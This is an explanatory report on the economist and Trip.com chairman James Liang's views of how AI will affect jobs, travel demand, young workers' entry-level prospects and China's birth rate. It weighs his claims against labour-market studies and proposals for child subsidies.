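# James Liang on AI, Jobs and Unemployment

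## Who James Liang is and what the dispute about AI and jobs concerns

James Liang (梁建章, Liang Jianzhang) is a Chinese economist and businessman. He co-founded the online travel agency Ctrip in 1999 and chairs Trip.com Group, the company that grew out of it. He is also a research professor of economics at Peking University's Guanghua School of Management. Many Chinese readers know him better for his long campaign for higher birth rates.

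As AI has moved into office work, Liang has also begun to comment regularly on what people will do once machines do much of their present work. He expects AI to take over the repetitive tasks, and people to turn to inventing things, spending time together, traveling and raising children. He is more worried about young people, who may find that AI already does the simple work that beginners used to learn from.

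### An economist with a travel company

Liang came to economics late. His Peking University faculty profile, *James Liang*, lists a programme for gifted teenagers at Fudan University (1985), a master's in computer science from Georgia Tech (1989) and a doctorate in economics from Stanford (2011). He founded Ctrip with three partners in 1999 and was its chief executive from 2000 to 2006, when he gave up the post to become a student again while the company was thriving. His teachers at Stanford included the labour economist Edward Lazear and the Nobel laureate Gary Becker, according to the newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News). He returned as chief executive from 2013 to 2016, according to a biography from 北京大学国家发展研究院, the university's National School of Development.

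His research is about innovation, entrepreneurship and labour markets. With the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and others, he ran experiments on working from home. The latest, published in *Nature* in 2024, found that a hybrid schedule helped a company keep its staff and did not hurt their performance. His 2018 paper with Lazear and Hui Wang is closer to the subject of this report. *人口结构与企业家精神* (2018), 北京大学国家发展研究院's notice for a lecture Liang gave on the paper, summarises its theory. Founding a firm takes energy, which fades with age, and business skill, which people pick up in senior posts. Where older workers hold most of those posts, the young do not get the practice. In international survey data, a median age one standard deviation lower was associated with a rate of new business formation 2.5 percentage points higher. The paper's central worry, that young people are shut out of the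 posts in which they would have learned, also appears in what Liang now says about AI.

He writes for the general public on the WeChat account 绕梁说 and in a column on population and the economy for the financial news site Caixin. His author page there, 财新网's *梁建章*, lists twenty pieces between late October 2025 and mid-June 2026. Only one has AI in its title, and that piece is about the birth rate.

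Liang has a stake in two parts of his argument, and the first stake is commercial. He made his fullest recent forecast about AI and travel in November 2026, at Trip.com's conference for business partners. China Daily reported in *Trip.com vows investment for tourism push* (2026) that the company had promised in June to spend 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) over five years on promoting China as a destination. Because his company sells hotel rooms and flights, Liang has a strong incentive to believe that people with free time will travel. He may still be right, but the claim needs support from people who do not sell travel.

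The dispute also bears on Liang's campaign to raise birth rates. He opposed the one-child policy, co-founded the YuWa Population Research Institute, and has Trip.com pay its employees 10,000 yuan a year for each new child until the child turns five. He bases the campaign on a philosophy he calls innovationism, which holds that the purpose of human life is to create new things and hand them on. He argues that more people means more researchers and so more invention. Gordon (2026), in *China's birth rate just hit its lowest point since 1949*, an interview for *Fortune*, contrasted Liang's view with a June 2026 paper by a team led by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. The team found that lower birth rates went with faster growth in output per working-age adult and left total output unchanged, and they suggest that companies short of young workers invested in labour-saving technology.

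### Unemployment, jobs and tasks

The fear that machines will leave people without work is at least two centuries old. The standard name for such joblessness, technological unemployment, comes from John Maynard Keynes, who defined it in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) as unemployment that arises because we find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it. By this definition, it can occur even when new uses for labour exist, if they come too late. The definition excludes much ordinary unemployment, such as recession layoffs in which no machine replaced anyone.

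Keynes thought technological unemployment would be "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected living standards in the richer countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century, and people to work perhaps fifteen hours a week. He worried more about what they would do with their leisure, and Liang's talk of travel and children largely addresses that concern.

Much of the current dispute is about whether AI replaces whole jobs or only some of the tasks in them. A clerk at a travel agency, for example, compares fares, fills in booking forms, rebooks passengers after cancelled flights and calms stranded travellers. AI may take over the first two tasks while the clerk stays employed. Lu Ming, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, made a strong version of this argument at a forum in September 2026, which Pan (2026) covered in *AI会抢走我们的工作吗？*. He said that AI replaces only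 abilities, not employment or occupations. In his view, machines take over standardised, repetitive abilities, and people keep those that are hard to codify, such as empathy, judgement and organising others.

The distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring than Lu suggests. Suppose an agency has ten clerks who each spend 40% of their time on fares and forms. If AI does that work and the agency sells no more trips than before, six clerks can do the rest, so the occupation survives but four people lose their jobs. Chinese workers seem to understand this. Zhuang (2026), in *AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器*, cites a survey by Tencent and Fudan University in which 54.3% of 6,691 respondents felt uneasy that AI could do the core tasks of their job, while 62.0% feared losing out to a person who used AI better.

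### How automation can raise the demand for labour

Whether those four clerks find work depends on what else the technology does. Peng Wensheng, a former head of the research institute of the investment bank CICC, illustrates this with a small factory in *彭文生：AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧* (2026). One worker can mind two machines, so if the owner goes from two machines to four, the factory needs a second worker, and machines and people increase together. If a better control system then lets one worker mind four machines, the second worker has to go. Demand must double, so that the factory runs eight machines, just to bring employment back to two workers.

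Economists usually identify three ways such a recovery can happen. Guo (2026), in *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？*, reports a version by the scholars Zhang Yun and Yang Weiguo, who contrast them with machines directly replacing people.

One way automation affects employment is through prices. Automation lowers costs, competition lowers prices, and customers buy more. The number of workers an industry needs is its sales divided by output per worker, so if output per worker doubles, sales must more than double before the industry hires. In the simplest case, labour is the only cost and firms pass the whole saving on to customers, so the price halves. Employment then varies with *a*<sup>ε−1</sup>, where *a* is output per worker and ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. The industry adds workers if the elasticity is above one and sheds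 them if it is below one. Few households buy twice as many washing machines when the price halves, but they have money left over, and spending it may create jobs in a quite different industry.

Automation can also make the remaining human work more valuable, because someone has to do what the machine cannot. Peng gives the example of ride-hailing drivers. A good taxi driver once needed months or years to learn a city's streets. Satellite navigation took over that task, so millions of people without that knowledge could drive for a living. The same change also wiped out the value of what the old drivers knew.

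Finally, technology creates new occupations. Guo mentions AI trainers and algorithm testers alongside couriers and live-stream sellers. In the theory Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out in *Automation and New Tasks*, new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines always raise the demand for labour, an effect they call reinstatement. The effect can be weak, however. Using US industry data, they traced the slower growth of employment over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

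### The Baumol effect

Liang's own argument relies on a fourth idea, about services that machines do not improve. In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed that playing a string quartet took as many musicians and as many minutes as in Schubert's day, yet musicians' pay had risen enormously. Pay rose because concert halls have to compete for people who could earn more elsewhere. So as productivity grows in the rest of the economy, services that are hard to automate become more expensive relative to everything else.

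A hypothetical economy has two products, kettles and guided tours. Labour is the only cost, and everybody earns the same wage. A factory worker makes ten kettles a day and a guide leads one tour. Then factory productivity doubles.

| | Before | After, if wages double | After, if wages stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily wage | 400 yuan | 800 yuan | 400 yuan |
| Kettles per worker per day | 10 | 20 | 20 |
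| Price of a kettle | 40 yuan | 40 yuan | 20 yuan |
| Tours per guide per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Price of a tour | 400 yuan | 800 yuan | 400 yuan |
| Kettles that cost as much as one tour | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Either way, the tour's price in kettles doubles, although the guide does nothing differently. A day's wage still buys one tour, and it now buys twenty kettles instead of ten. People lose out if their pay stays at 400 yuan while other people's pay doubles.

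The example also shows how jobs move. Suppose 90 people work in this economy, 45 in each trade, and produce 450 kettles and 45 tours a day. If people still want ten kettles for every tour after the change, 30 factory workers will make 600 kettles a day and 60 guides will give 60 tours. A third of the factory workers will have become guides, and everyone can consume more of both.

Liang applies this reasoning to travel. According to 快科技's *AI替代大量人类工作后干什么？* (2026), he told the partner conference that appliances, clothes, games and short videos will keep getting cheaper. *梁建章：旅行不可能被AI或者机器人替代* (东方财富网, 2026) reports his prediction that growth will come only in industries that resist automation and serve what he calls spiritual needs, because their prices hold steady or rise.

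The argument about prices extends to jobs only under two further conditions, and both were unstated assumptions in the kettle economy example. People must keep wanting tours as tours become relatively more expensive, and the displaced factory workers must find work as guides at the going wage. Baumol's mechanism works because employers compete for scarce workers. If AI instead leaves many people looking for work at once, and half of them apply to be guides, guides' pay falls. The Baumol effect therefore describes what happens in an economy that stays near full employment, but it cannot show that the economy will stay there.

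### Three separate claims

People who say that AI will destroy jobs may mean that total employment will fall, that particular groups will be worse off, or that the change will happen faster than people can adapt. Any of these can be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

There is little sign so far of a fall in total employment in China. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, found no marked AI shock to Chinese employment as of November 2026. But Cai (2026), in *蔡昉：防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”*, also describes a slow deterioration. He subtracts the yearly net increase in urban employment from the official count of new urban jobs and treats the difference as jobs destroyed. Over the past decade or so, the count of new jobs has been fairly stable while the number destroyed has grown, so the net gain has shrunk, though it remains positive. The measure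 does not separate jobs lost to AI from those lost to older automation or the decline of whole industries.

Total employment can also hold steady while some workers lose heavily. A city that loses 10,000 bookkeeping jobs and gains 10,000 in delivery and elder care reports no change in the total. Zhang Zhiwei (2026), in *悲观者正确，乐观者前行*, sets out an argument by the scholars Yao Wei and Jiang Qian, who expect polarisation more than mass unemployment, with mid-level office jobs shrinking and informal work spreading while the total holds steady. Peng is far more optimistic about total employment but sees early signs of much the same pattern, with mid-level mental work losing value, creative direction gaining it and hands-on skill keeping it. Testing this requires data on employment and pay by age and occupation.

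The claim about speed is the one in Keynes's definition. Xing Ziqiang, Morgan Stanley's chief economist for China, argued at the forum that Pan covered that steam, electricity and the internet took decades to spread, which gave the workforce two or three generations to retrain, whereas AI may spread in about ten years. In a speech that Qi (2026) reported in *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显，提前应对需把握关键窗口期*, Cai said that new technologies did create more jobs in the end but destroyed jobs first, and that the interval is hardly noticeable in long-run data today. His example is the "Engels' pause", the decades in early industrial Britain when output climbed but workers' wages barely moved. The claim about speed concerns how long displaced people take to find comparable work, which national totals do not measure.

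Liang is only partly an optimist. He told Gordon that AI is going to be "capable of replacing most human jobs", which is as strong a premise as most pessimists use. His hope is about what people will do with their lives afterwards, which includes more than paid work. His warning about entry-level jobs is specifically about young people, and it could hold even if everything he says about travel comes true.

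### Why the question presses in China

Qian and Yao (2026) report in *构建就业友好型发展方式，让大学生更好应对AI挑战* that China's universities produced 12.7 million graduates in 2026, up from 6.8 million in 2012. These graduates enter an economy that Xing describes as strong in supply and weak in demand. Weak demand limits how many jobs lower prices can create, since cheaper output creates jobs only if people buy it. In October 2026 the General Office of the State Council issued an opinion with 18 tasks meant to make AI adoption friendlier to employment.

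The country is also ageing. The birth rate fell to 5.63 per thousand people in 2025, the lowest since 1949. Peng argues that a robot causes no unemployment when it fills the place of a retired worker whom nobody can replace, but may do so when a factory buys it because robots have become cheap. He also expects AI to displace brain work faster in the United States, where higher wages mean a larger saving from each replaced employee. But a shortage of factory workers does little for a graduate who trained for an office job. Qian and Yao report that employers who cannot find field engineers able to handle both machinery and code have less and less need of people for routine work.

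## Which human work Liang expects to last, and why

Liang has worked out his answer to what people will do after automation over about nine years. The main pieces are a speech from 2017, a podcast interview from June 2026 and the conference speech of November 2026. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI and robots take over repetitive work, starting with the handling of information.
2. People still have to choose which problems are worth solving and judge what other people need, so innovation becomes the main part of human work.
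3. Automated goods and digital entertainment become very cheap, and people have more free time.
4. Time and money therefore move to experiences that resist automation, above all travel, and to family life.

Liang's claims about repetitive work and innovation concern what machines can do, while his claims about cheap goods and travel concern what people will buy. Drawing conclusions about jobs from what people will buy requires further assumptions.

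### Edison's light bulb

Liang made the case for human innovation at a University of Chicago Booth School of Business forum, years before ChatGPT. CGTN's *Expert*, an undated news report of the speech, names the speaker as Liang Jianzhang, co-founder of Ctrip, and mentions an AI plan that China's State Council had unveiled in July. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* dates that plan to 2017, so he most likely spoke in the second half of that year.

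Liang defined innovation as a useful and original combination of existing knowledge, and split it into four tasks, using Edison's light bulb as his example. First, the inventor asks what device and material can produce light. Second, the inventor lists the possible solutions, in this case every material that can be made to glow, and decides how to score them, such as by the most light for the least cost. Third, the inventor tries the most promising candidates, and fourth, tests whether the best one works in different conditions. Liang called the last two tasks "micro" innovation and expected AI to speed them up greatly. He called the first two "macro" innovation, which draws on several disciplines and on a sense of what people need, and said machines could not replace people in it.

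His definition doesn't fit well with that conclusion. If an invention is a combination of things already known, then finding one is a search, and computers are good at searching. The human work safest from automation is deciding how to score the results, because a catalogue of materials can't show what people want light for, but that work is much narrower than "innovation".

Liang expected robots to take over information processing in the near future, but not to replace service workers. Only in the very long run, "maybe 50 years or more", would robots do all routine jobs, including services. Innovation would then be the only growing sector, and demand for it would be infinite because people's expectations of health, travel and entertainment have no limit. Gan Jianping of the investment firm Qiming Venture predicted a group of "useless" people with no work to do. Both men could be right, because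 infinite demand for new things keeps people employed only if making those things takes a lot of people.

In CEOInterviews' *Innovation and Heritage Are the Same Coin with James Liang* (2026), a transcript of the June podcast, Liang puts innovators at about 2% of the population today and expects 5%, maybe 10%. Innovation would therefore occupy at most eight more people in every hundred. He suggests two things everyone else can do, which are to innovate in experiences and to raise a family. As an example of the first, a travel blogger finds a hiking trail that is at its best at a certain hour, leads customers there, and makes "not a lot, but good money". He calls raising a family rewarding and meaningful, but it is currently unpaid, so most of the paid work in his future has to come from experiences.

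### Service work since ChatGPT

Nine years into the fifty-year period, the forecast for services has already failed in one area. Li Qiang, a vice president of the recruitment platform Zhaopin, said that openings in customer service, editing and visual-interaction roles had shrunk since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while AI-related hiring had surged, according to Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China's Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026). The change has also reached Liang's own company, Trip.com, whose chief operating officer, Xing Xiong, told the travel-industry site PhocusWire that "the easier work is already taken over by AI".

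But answering customers by phone or chat is also information processing, which Liang expected to be replaced first, so he had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* draws it by physical presence. Travel agents and tour guides are both service workers, but travel agents are far more exposed to AI. By its rough estimate, about 72% of China's workforce must work in person, compared with 47% in the United States. Liang now makes nearly the same distinction. In the podcast he said that a business which organises information without touching the physical world is "prone to be replaced or disrupted", and that hotel rooms and airline seats are harder for an AI agent to handle because their numbers and prices change by the minute. He limited this forecast to the next few years.

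Liang's early view of ChatGPT is harder to establish. A search found no openly readable text by him from 2023 or 2024 on chatbots and jobs, and so no list of occupations from him. Caixin published *The Safest and Most Endangered Jobs in a ChatGPT World* in 2023, but its open page has no byline, and there is no good reason to treat it as Liang's.

His idea that AI removes the repetitive part of a job and leaves the rest has better support. ShanghaiTech University analyzed Chinese online recruitment from late 2023 to April 2026, Yicai Global reported. More than a quarter of newly advertised positions were highly exposed to replacement by AI, but about 21 million positions, 18.6% of the total, came from regrouping tasks into new combinations. However, the data cover only advertisements, so a firm that closes three narrow jobs and opens one broad one would appear as a source of new work.

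### Innovation after the AI proofs

In October 2026 AI did some of the work that Liang had reserved for people. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is intractable. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof uses a completely new construction. In Liang's scheme, coming up with a new kind of solution belongs to macro innovation. But a person, Subhash Khot, posed the question in 2002, and other researchers decided that it mattered.

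The proof therefore does not refute Liang's claim that people must choose the problems. To test that claim fairly, researchers would let an AI pick its own research topics and check some years later whether anybody had needed the answers.

By June 2026 Liang was making a different argument from the claim that machines cannot innovate. In the podcast he said that people should want to stay in control of innovation. People remember little, he said, but they are good at distilling, and the world fortunately runs on simple principles, so a person with a concise model of it can still direct the work. He described three possible endings: people remain the masters, AI looks after them as a mother looks after children (an idea he credits to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton), or they end up as pets or slaves. Avoiding the last two, he said, takes a large, well-educated and hardworking population. He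 told Gordon that without more people, "we'll just yield our control to AI".

Liang's view of what people ought to keep in their hands is a value judgment that no theorem can refute, but his point about population can be checked against his own numbers. He guesses that human brains together exceed artificial ones by a factor of somewhere between tens of thousands and a million, and that the balance will tip in 10 or 15 years. Closing a gap of 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, and closing a gap of a million takes about 20, so at a steady pace artificial capacity must double every 6 to 14 months. Doubling the human population would therefore delay the crossover by only 6 to 14 months, and a child born now needs more than twenty years to become a researcher. On these numbers, higher birth rates cannot keep human capacity ahead, though a larger population may help in other ways. Liang says, for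 instance, that small countries will end up outsourcing most critical decisions to the United States and China.

Control doesn't need many employees either, since a small committee can hold a veto. Liang wants many innovators because nobody knows where the next breakthrough will come from, so no state or large company can plan it and individuals have to try things. That is a good argument against central planning, but AI agents can also try many things at once.

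### Innovationism

Liang's deeper reason for wanting people to keep inventing comes from his philosophy of innovationism, which treats innovation and heritage as the same achievement. In the podcast he says that "to innovate successfully is measured by how much heritage you generate". Heritage includes children, technology, art, philosophy and culture, and a good innovation is one that lasts. He takes the concern with lineage from Confucian thought and adds progress, which he thinks older philosophers neglected because they saw so little of it in their lifetimes.

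He also describes human flourishing as expansion in space and time. People spread through space by travelling, and perhaps one day by leaving Earth, and through time by passing on their knowledge and genes. This philosophy covers both his travel company and his campaign for more births. At the November conference, according to DoNews (2026), in *携程梁建章阐释旅行四层价值*, he said travel has philosophical value as well as economic, psychological and social value, because it extends humanity's living space, its dimension in time and the limits of innovation. Population matters to this philosophy because he expects old societies to stop producing new things. Bi (2026), in *Interview with James Liang on Demography and Innovation*, sums up the danger as cultural and technological stagnation.

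Durability is an odd standard for someone who wants people to do the innovating, because work made by machines can last too. A correct proof of the Unique Games Conjecture will last as long as mathematics does, even if a machine finds it. Liang also needs the premise that creating things is good for the person who does it, and he does hold that view. He says people who live on savings or a government basic income can have a pleasant time, but "it's not as meaningful a life". He may well be right, and that gives people a reason to write, invent and raise children even if a machine could do better, but it doesn't give employers a reason to pay them. This has already happened in chess, where computers have beaten the best players for decades and millions of people still play, but very few make a living from it.

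### Connection ability and the case for travel

In his speech of 19 November 2026, Liang said that the repetitive part of work will disappear and innovation will become the most important part. At home, he expects machines to do more of the chores and time with family, especially children, to matter more as a result. He also expects travel to take up a growing share of leisure. 东方财富网 also reported his forecasts of around 6% growth for traditional leisure, sightseeing and business travel, 8% to 10% for wellness and sports trips, and more than 10% for theatre and music festivals at tourist sites.

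Liang ranks connection ability (连接力), the capacity to form ties with other people, among the most important human abilities in the age of AI, and he told the conference that travel is a good way to train it, 快科技 reported. His reasoning comes from his model of innovation. In the podcast, he explains that a country's capacity to innovate depends on how many able people it has and how much they exchange ideas, at home and abroad, just as both the number of neurons and the connections between them matter in a brain. *携程全球合作伙伴峰会在悉尼举行* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a more qualified version of his remarks, in which remote communication and trade also build ties, but deep exchange sometimes still requires meeting in person.

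Judging by what Liang says about offices, meeting in person can be decisive, but only some of the time. He estimates that people do about half their work alone and need intense conversation for perhaps a quarter of the week, and that two days in the office are more than enough. But connection ability is a quality of workers, like the empathy that Lu Ming counts among the things people will keep, and how much workers earn from it depends on the job they use it in.

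Liang argues that travel resists automation because it is a "heavy" industry, in which somebody has to carry a person from far away to the destination. He also sees a threat to his forecast that people will shift from screens to travel. Games and the metaverse can supply cheap, low-level satisfaction and may replace people's wish to explore distant places. Games are hard to compete with because they cost almost nothing and people can play them without taking days off. Liang does not think the shift will happen by itself, and he told his partners that the travel industry has to make trips good enough and cheap enough to compete.

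The free time is not guaranteed either. Gordon points to some workplace data suggesting that AI has pushed people to work longer hours.

### From travel spending to travel jobs

Even if the spending comes, Liang's claim that AI and robots cannot replace travel does not show that they cannot replace the people who serve travellers. The claim is true of travellers, who have to be there in person, but a tourist on a beach in Hainan has made the same journey whether a receptionist or a machine handed over the room key. In 2017 Liang himself expected robots to take service jobs eventually.

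Parts of the industry are already moving that way. Trip.com's chief executive, Jane Sun, said in Sydney that the company had worked with more than 400 tourist sites to install self-service ticket machines in 24 languages, according to Xinhua. Trip.com's publicity in 财经网 (*携程亮相乌镇峰会*, 2026) says that orders placed with help from its AI assistant TripGenie rose about 400% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. Its trip-planning tool drafts day-by-day itineraries and can pass complicated requests to human planners. Liang predicts this division of labour, but the company does not say how many planners it needs. A sales director of the robot maker Unitree said at an industry forum in Hefei that humanoid robots were making steady advances in greeting and guiding visitors (中国旅游报, *深化数智赋能 共绘旅游发展新图景*, 2026). He sells the robots, so this is weak evidence of how well they work, but it shows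 which tasks their makers are targeting.

Travel adds jobs only if spending grows faster than revenue per worker. Liang forecasts that spending on ordinary tourism will grow 6% a year. At that rate, employment grows by about 1.9% a year if revenue per worker rises 4% a year, but shrinks by about 1.9% a year if automation pushes the rise to 8%. Liang gives no figure for revenue per worker, so his forecast doesn't show whether travel will add jobs.

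More visitors do seem to mean more work, at least for now. A manager at a Kunming travel agency told the Sydney conference that her firm had gone from about 68 tour groups a quarter to more than 400 after it began working with Trip.com's overseas platform. That increase very likely required more guides and drivers. A speaker from a hotel group in Yiwu said it had added halal meals for foreign guests and adjusted its staffing and purchasing. Neither speaker gave a headcount, though, and both were guests of Trip.com, whose platform they praised.

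The other difficulty is who will pay for travel. Liang calls it the form of entertainment that costs the most money as well as time, and a bookkeeper who loses her job to software has more time but less money. Fortune (2026) describes rapid AI adoption in China putting people out of work, in fields from programming to script writing, or making them afraid of losing their jobs, and people with that fear tend to save. The Baumol effect makes this worse for anyone whose pay lags behind, because services that resist automation become relatively more expensive. Total travel spending could still grow if the gains from AI go to a prosperous minority who take expensive trips. The jobs would then depend on how much of that minority's income goes to guides and cooks, and how much to the owners of hotels and aircraft.

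Foreign visitors could partly replace the spending of Chinese travelers who lose their jobs, since they bring wages earned elsewhere. Trip.com estimates that its overseas platforms served about 20 million visitors to mainland China in 2025, who spent roughly $1,200 each, or $24 billion in total. But this helps only while wages hold up in the visitors' home countries, and it cannot work for every country at once. In the podcast, Liang mentions basic income only as something that might let people drift, and he doesn't explain how people without work would pay for the travel he expects.

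Liang's commercial interest casts more doubt on some of these claims than on others. He was speaking to hotels and tour operators whose business his company wants, and he told them that its promotional budget might bring in more than a trillion yuan of tourist spending, which is a reason to discount the growth rates. But he volunteered the point about games, which does not help his sales pitch, and he had already named travel as a field of unlimited demand in 2017, along with health and entertainment. Trip.com also earns its commission on a hotel room whether people or robots staff the hotel, so even if its chairman is right about where the money will go, his forecast is poor evidence about who will be employed.

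## Young workers and child-raising: what Liang thinks AI makes harder

Liang's optimism does not extend to people looking for their first job. Since September 2025 he has argued that AI takes away the simple work beginners used to do, and that one result will be fewer children. Nearly all his remedies address the shortage of children rather than the shortage of first jobs.

### From a lost first job to a later family

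Liang first made the argument in a column, *How AI Is Squeezing Young People's Family Plans* (Caixin, 2025). He argued that firms using AI hire fewer juniors, so young people stay at university longer to qualify for better posts, which delays their careers, marriage and children. As a sign of longer study, he cited the 2025 intakes at two elite universities. Nanjing University took in 4,113 undergraduates and 9,222 graduate students, and Fudan planned for 4,000 undergraduates and 12,000 graduate students.

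Liang (2026) gives ages for this sequence in *义务教育应该延伸为义务养育* ("Compulsory education should extend to compulsory child-raising"). A Chinese woman usually finishes a bachelor's degree at about 22 and a master's at about 25. Women's average age at first marriage rose from 23.28 in 2000 to 27.95 in 2020, and their average age at first birth rose from 24.3 in 2006 to 28.63 in 2024. The marriage rate fell from 9.9 per thousand people in 2013 to 4.3 in 2024, which lowers the number of births because few Chinese women have children outside marriage.

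All of the rise in marriage age that Liang quotes, and most of the rise in age at first birth, happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A woman who had her first child at 28 in 2024 probably left university around 2018, before chatbots could have affected her search for a first job. The figures are consistent with his claim that long study and late marriage go together, but they don't yet show whether AI lengthens study or delays marriage.

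In March 2026 Liang widened the argument in a column that Caixin published in English as *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust*. He argues that careers, entertainment and family compete for the same money, time and emotional energy. AI makes skilled careers more demanding, because people have to keep learning, and it supplies endless entertainment that adapts to each user. It also makes children more expensive, because parents pay for more schooling to prepare them for a harder job market. This is close to the Baumol effect, since raising a child takes about as many hours as it ever did while the alternatives get cheaper or better.

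It is also nearly the opposite of his hopeful forecast, in which machines do the chores and people spend the time they save on their families. He told Gordon that AI could give young people "more time and financial help to raise bigger families". The two views are compatible only if someone directs the gains from AI to parents, which Liang wants the state to do.

### What has happened to junior jobs

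The first step in Liang's chain has the best support. He took it from *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by two Harvard doctoral students, Hosseini and Lichtinger. "Seniority-biased" means that the technology lowers demand for junior workers more than for senior ones. The paper's first version covered 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. The latest version, from May 2026, covers 65 million workers at about 281,000 firms and uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from 2015 to 2025.

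To find out which firms had adopted AI, they searched the advertisements for AI-related words. They then used a language model to identify which of the flagged advertisements were for "GenAI integrators", people whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which accounted for 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of employment.

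Until the end of 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. From early 2023 it fell behind at the adopters, and after six quarters the gap was about 9%. Liang quoted the figure of 7.7% from the paper's first version. Senior employment at adopters showed no break in trend.

The 9% fall is relative to non-adopters. If two groups of firms each start with 100 juniors, and the non-adopters grow to 110 while the adopters stay at 100, the adopters are 9% behind although nobody has lost a job. Juniors who were already employed seem to have fared similarly, since Hosseini and Lichtinger trace most of the gap to slower hiring. Compared with juniors elsewhere, those at adopting firms became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted. As Liang says, the people who lose are those who have not yet been hired.

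It is harder to tell whether AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose in the same period, and technology firms were cutting back after a pandemic boom. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that the effect of AI is difficult to separate from such trends. Hosseini and Lichtinger partly address this by comparing juniors and seniors within the same firm and quarter, which removes any shock that hit both equally. They also find that junior employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 7% relative to less exposed ones. Still, the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. The two economists suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. Some of those jobs might then return if firms overestimated AI, but AI has improved so much since that I would not count on it.

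The national effect may also be small so far. If AI adopters have 16% of the junior posts in the sample, a 9% shortfall at those firms is about 1.4% of all junior posts in the sample, or less if other firms hired some of those juniors instead. A loss of that size is too small to change a country's birth rate much, though the method doesn't count firms whose staff use AI without an official project.

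In the World Bank working paper *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, Liu, Wang and Yu (2025) used 285 million US job advertisements from 2018 to mid-2025. They compared occupations to which AI applies about equally but which differ in how easily it could replace the worker, given such things as responsibility and the need to be physically present. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements in the more replaceable occupations fell by 12% on average relative to the others. The gap grew from 6% in the first year to 18% in the third. Losses were larger than average for jobs that asked for no advanced degree (18%) or no extensive experience (20%).

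Their breakdown by education also supports Liang's second step. In the first year, relative advertising fell by 12% for replaceable jobs requiring a high-school diploma and by 6% for those requiring a college degree, but rose by 5% for those requiring a master's or more. A student seeing those numbers would have good reason to stay at university. Juniors who do find work may also be worse off. IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025) reports declining wages and fewer job moves in the most exposed US industries, especially among juniors.

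All this evidence comes from outside China. Wages are lower in China, so firms there have less reason to replace workers. The closest Chinese material is testimony from Yang Bin, a management professor at Tsinghua University. He told Tang and Zhang (2026), in *AI时代初级岗位塌陷*, that internships were already getting scarcer before AI because companies worried about secrecy and continuity, and that AI will make them scarcer still.

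### A salary for parents

In May 2026, for International Workers' Day, Liang argued that raising a child is work and deserves a salary. In Caixin's *China's Demographic Crisis Requires a Radical Solution* (2026), he proposed 1,000 yuan a month for a first child, 2,000 for a second and 3,000 for each later one, until the child turns 18. By late October he had moved to a flat 2,000 yuan for every child. He compares the payment with free schooling and argues that the state should share the cost of a child because parents bear most of it, while everybody else gains a future worker and taxpayer. He adds that births have halved from about 16 million a year, so part of the education budget could go to parents.

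Two thousand yuan a month for 18 years comes to 432,000 yuan (2,000 × 12 × 18). For comparison:

| Amount per child | Yuan |
|---|---|
| Present national subsidy (3,600 a year to age three) | 10,800 |
| Liang's figure in mid-October 2026 | 200,000 |
| Singapore's package from April 2027, at most | about 330,000 |
| Average cost of a child in the countryside | 392,000 |
| Liang's 2,000 yuan a month | 432,000 |
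| Average cost of a child in China | 578,800 |
| Average cost of a child in towns and cities | 713,000 |

The 200,000-yuan figure comes from Liang's *中国如何维持800万的出生人口？* (2026), published two weeks before the 432,000-yuan proposal. The Singapore figure comes from his August column on that country. The cost estimates, which start with preparing for pregnancy, come from a report by his own population institute, listed on his Caixin page. The institute's chief researcher, Huang Wenzheng, said in *生养小孩也是工作，该有体面收入* (南风窗, 2026) that the total per child must grow 20- to 50-fold to stabilise births. Liang proposes a 40-fold increase.

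The monthly payment of 2,000 yuan per child could not replace a lost wage. Another report on the same page puts the average nursery fee in 2023 at 1,978 yuan a month, or 60.52% of disposable income per person, which makes that income about 3,270 yuan. That average includes children and pensioners, so if half the population works and earns all the income, a typical earner gets roughly 6,500 yuan, more than three times the payment. A parent of three would receive 6,000 yuan, close to a wage, but the average child costs 2,544 yuan a month, so without a wage the family would be 544 yuan short per child. The payment would almost exactly cover a nursery place, so its most likely effect on employment is to help parents keep the jobs they have.

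### Who would repay the bonds

Liang proposes a national child fund that would borrow through long-term bonds and repay them from later taxes, so that the taxpayers who benefit from today's children share the cost. If the fund covered only newborns at first, it would cost about 190 billion yuan in its first year, compared with the roughly 110 billion that central and local governments expect to spend on child subsidies in 2026. Once it covered 18 years of births, it would cost about 3.4 trillion yuan a year, or 2.4% of China's 2025 GDP, assuming the number of births stays at its present level.

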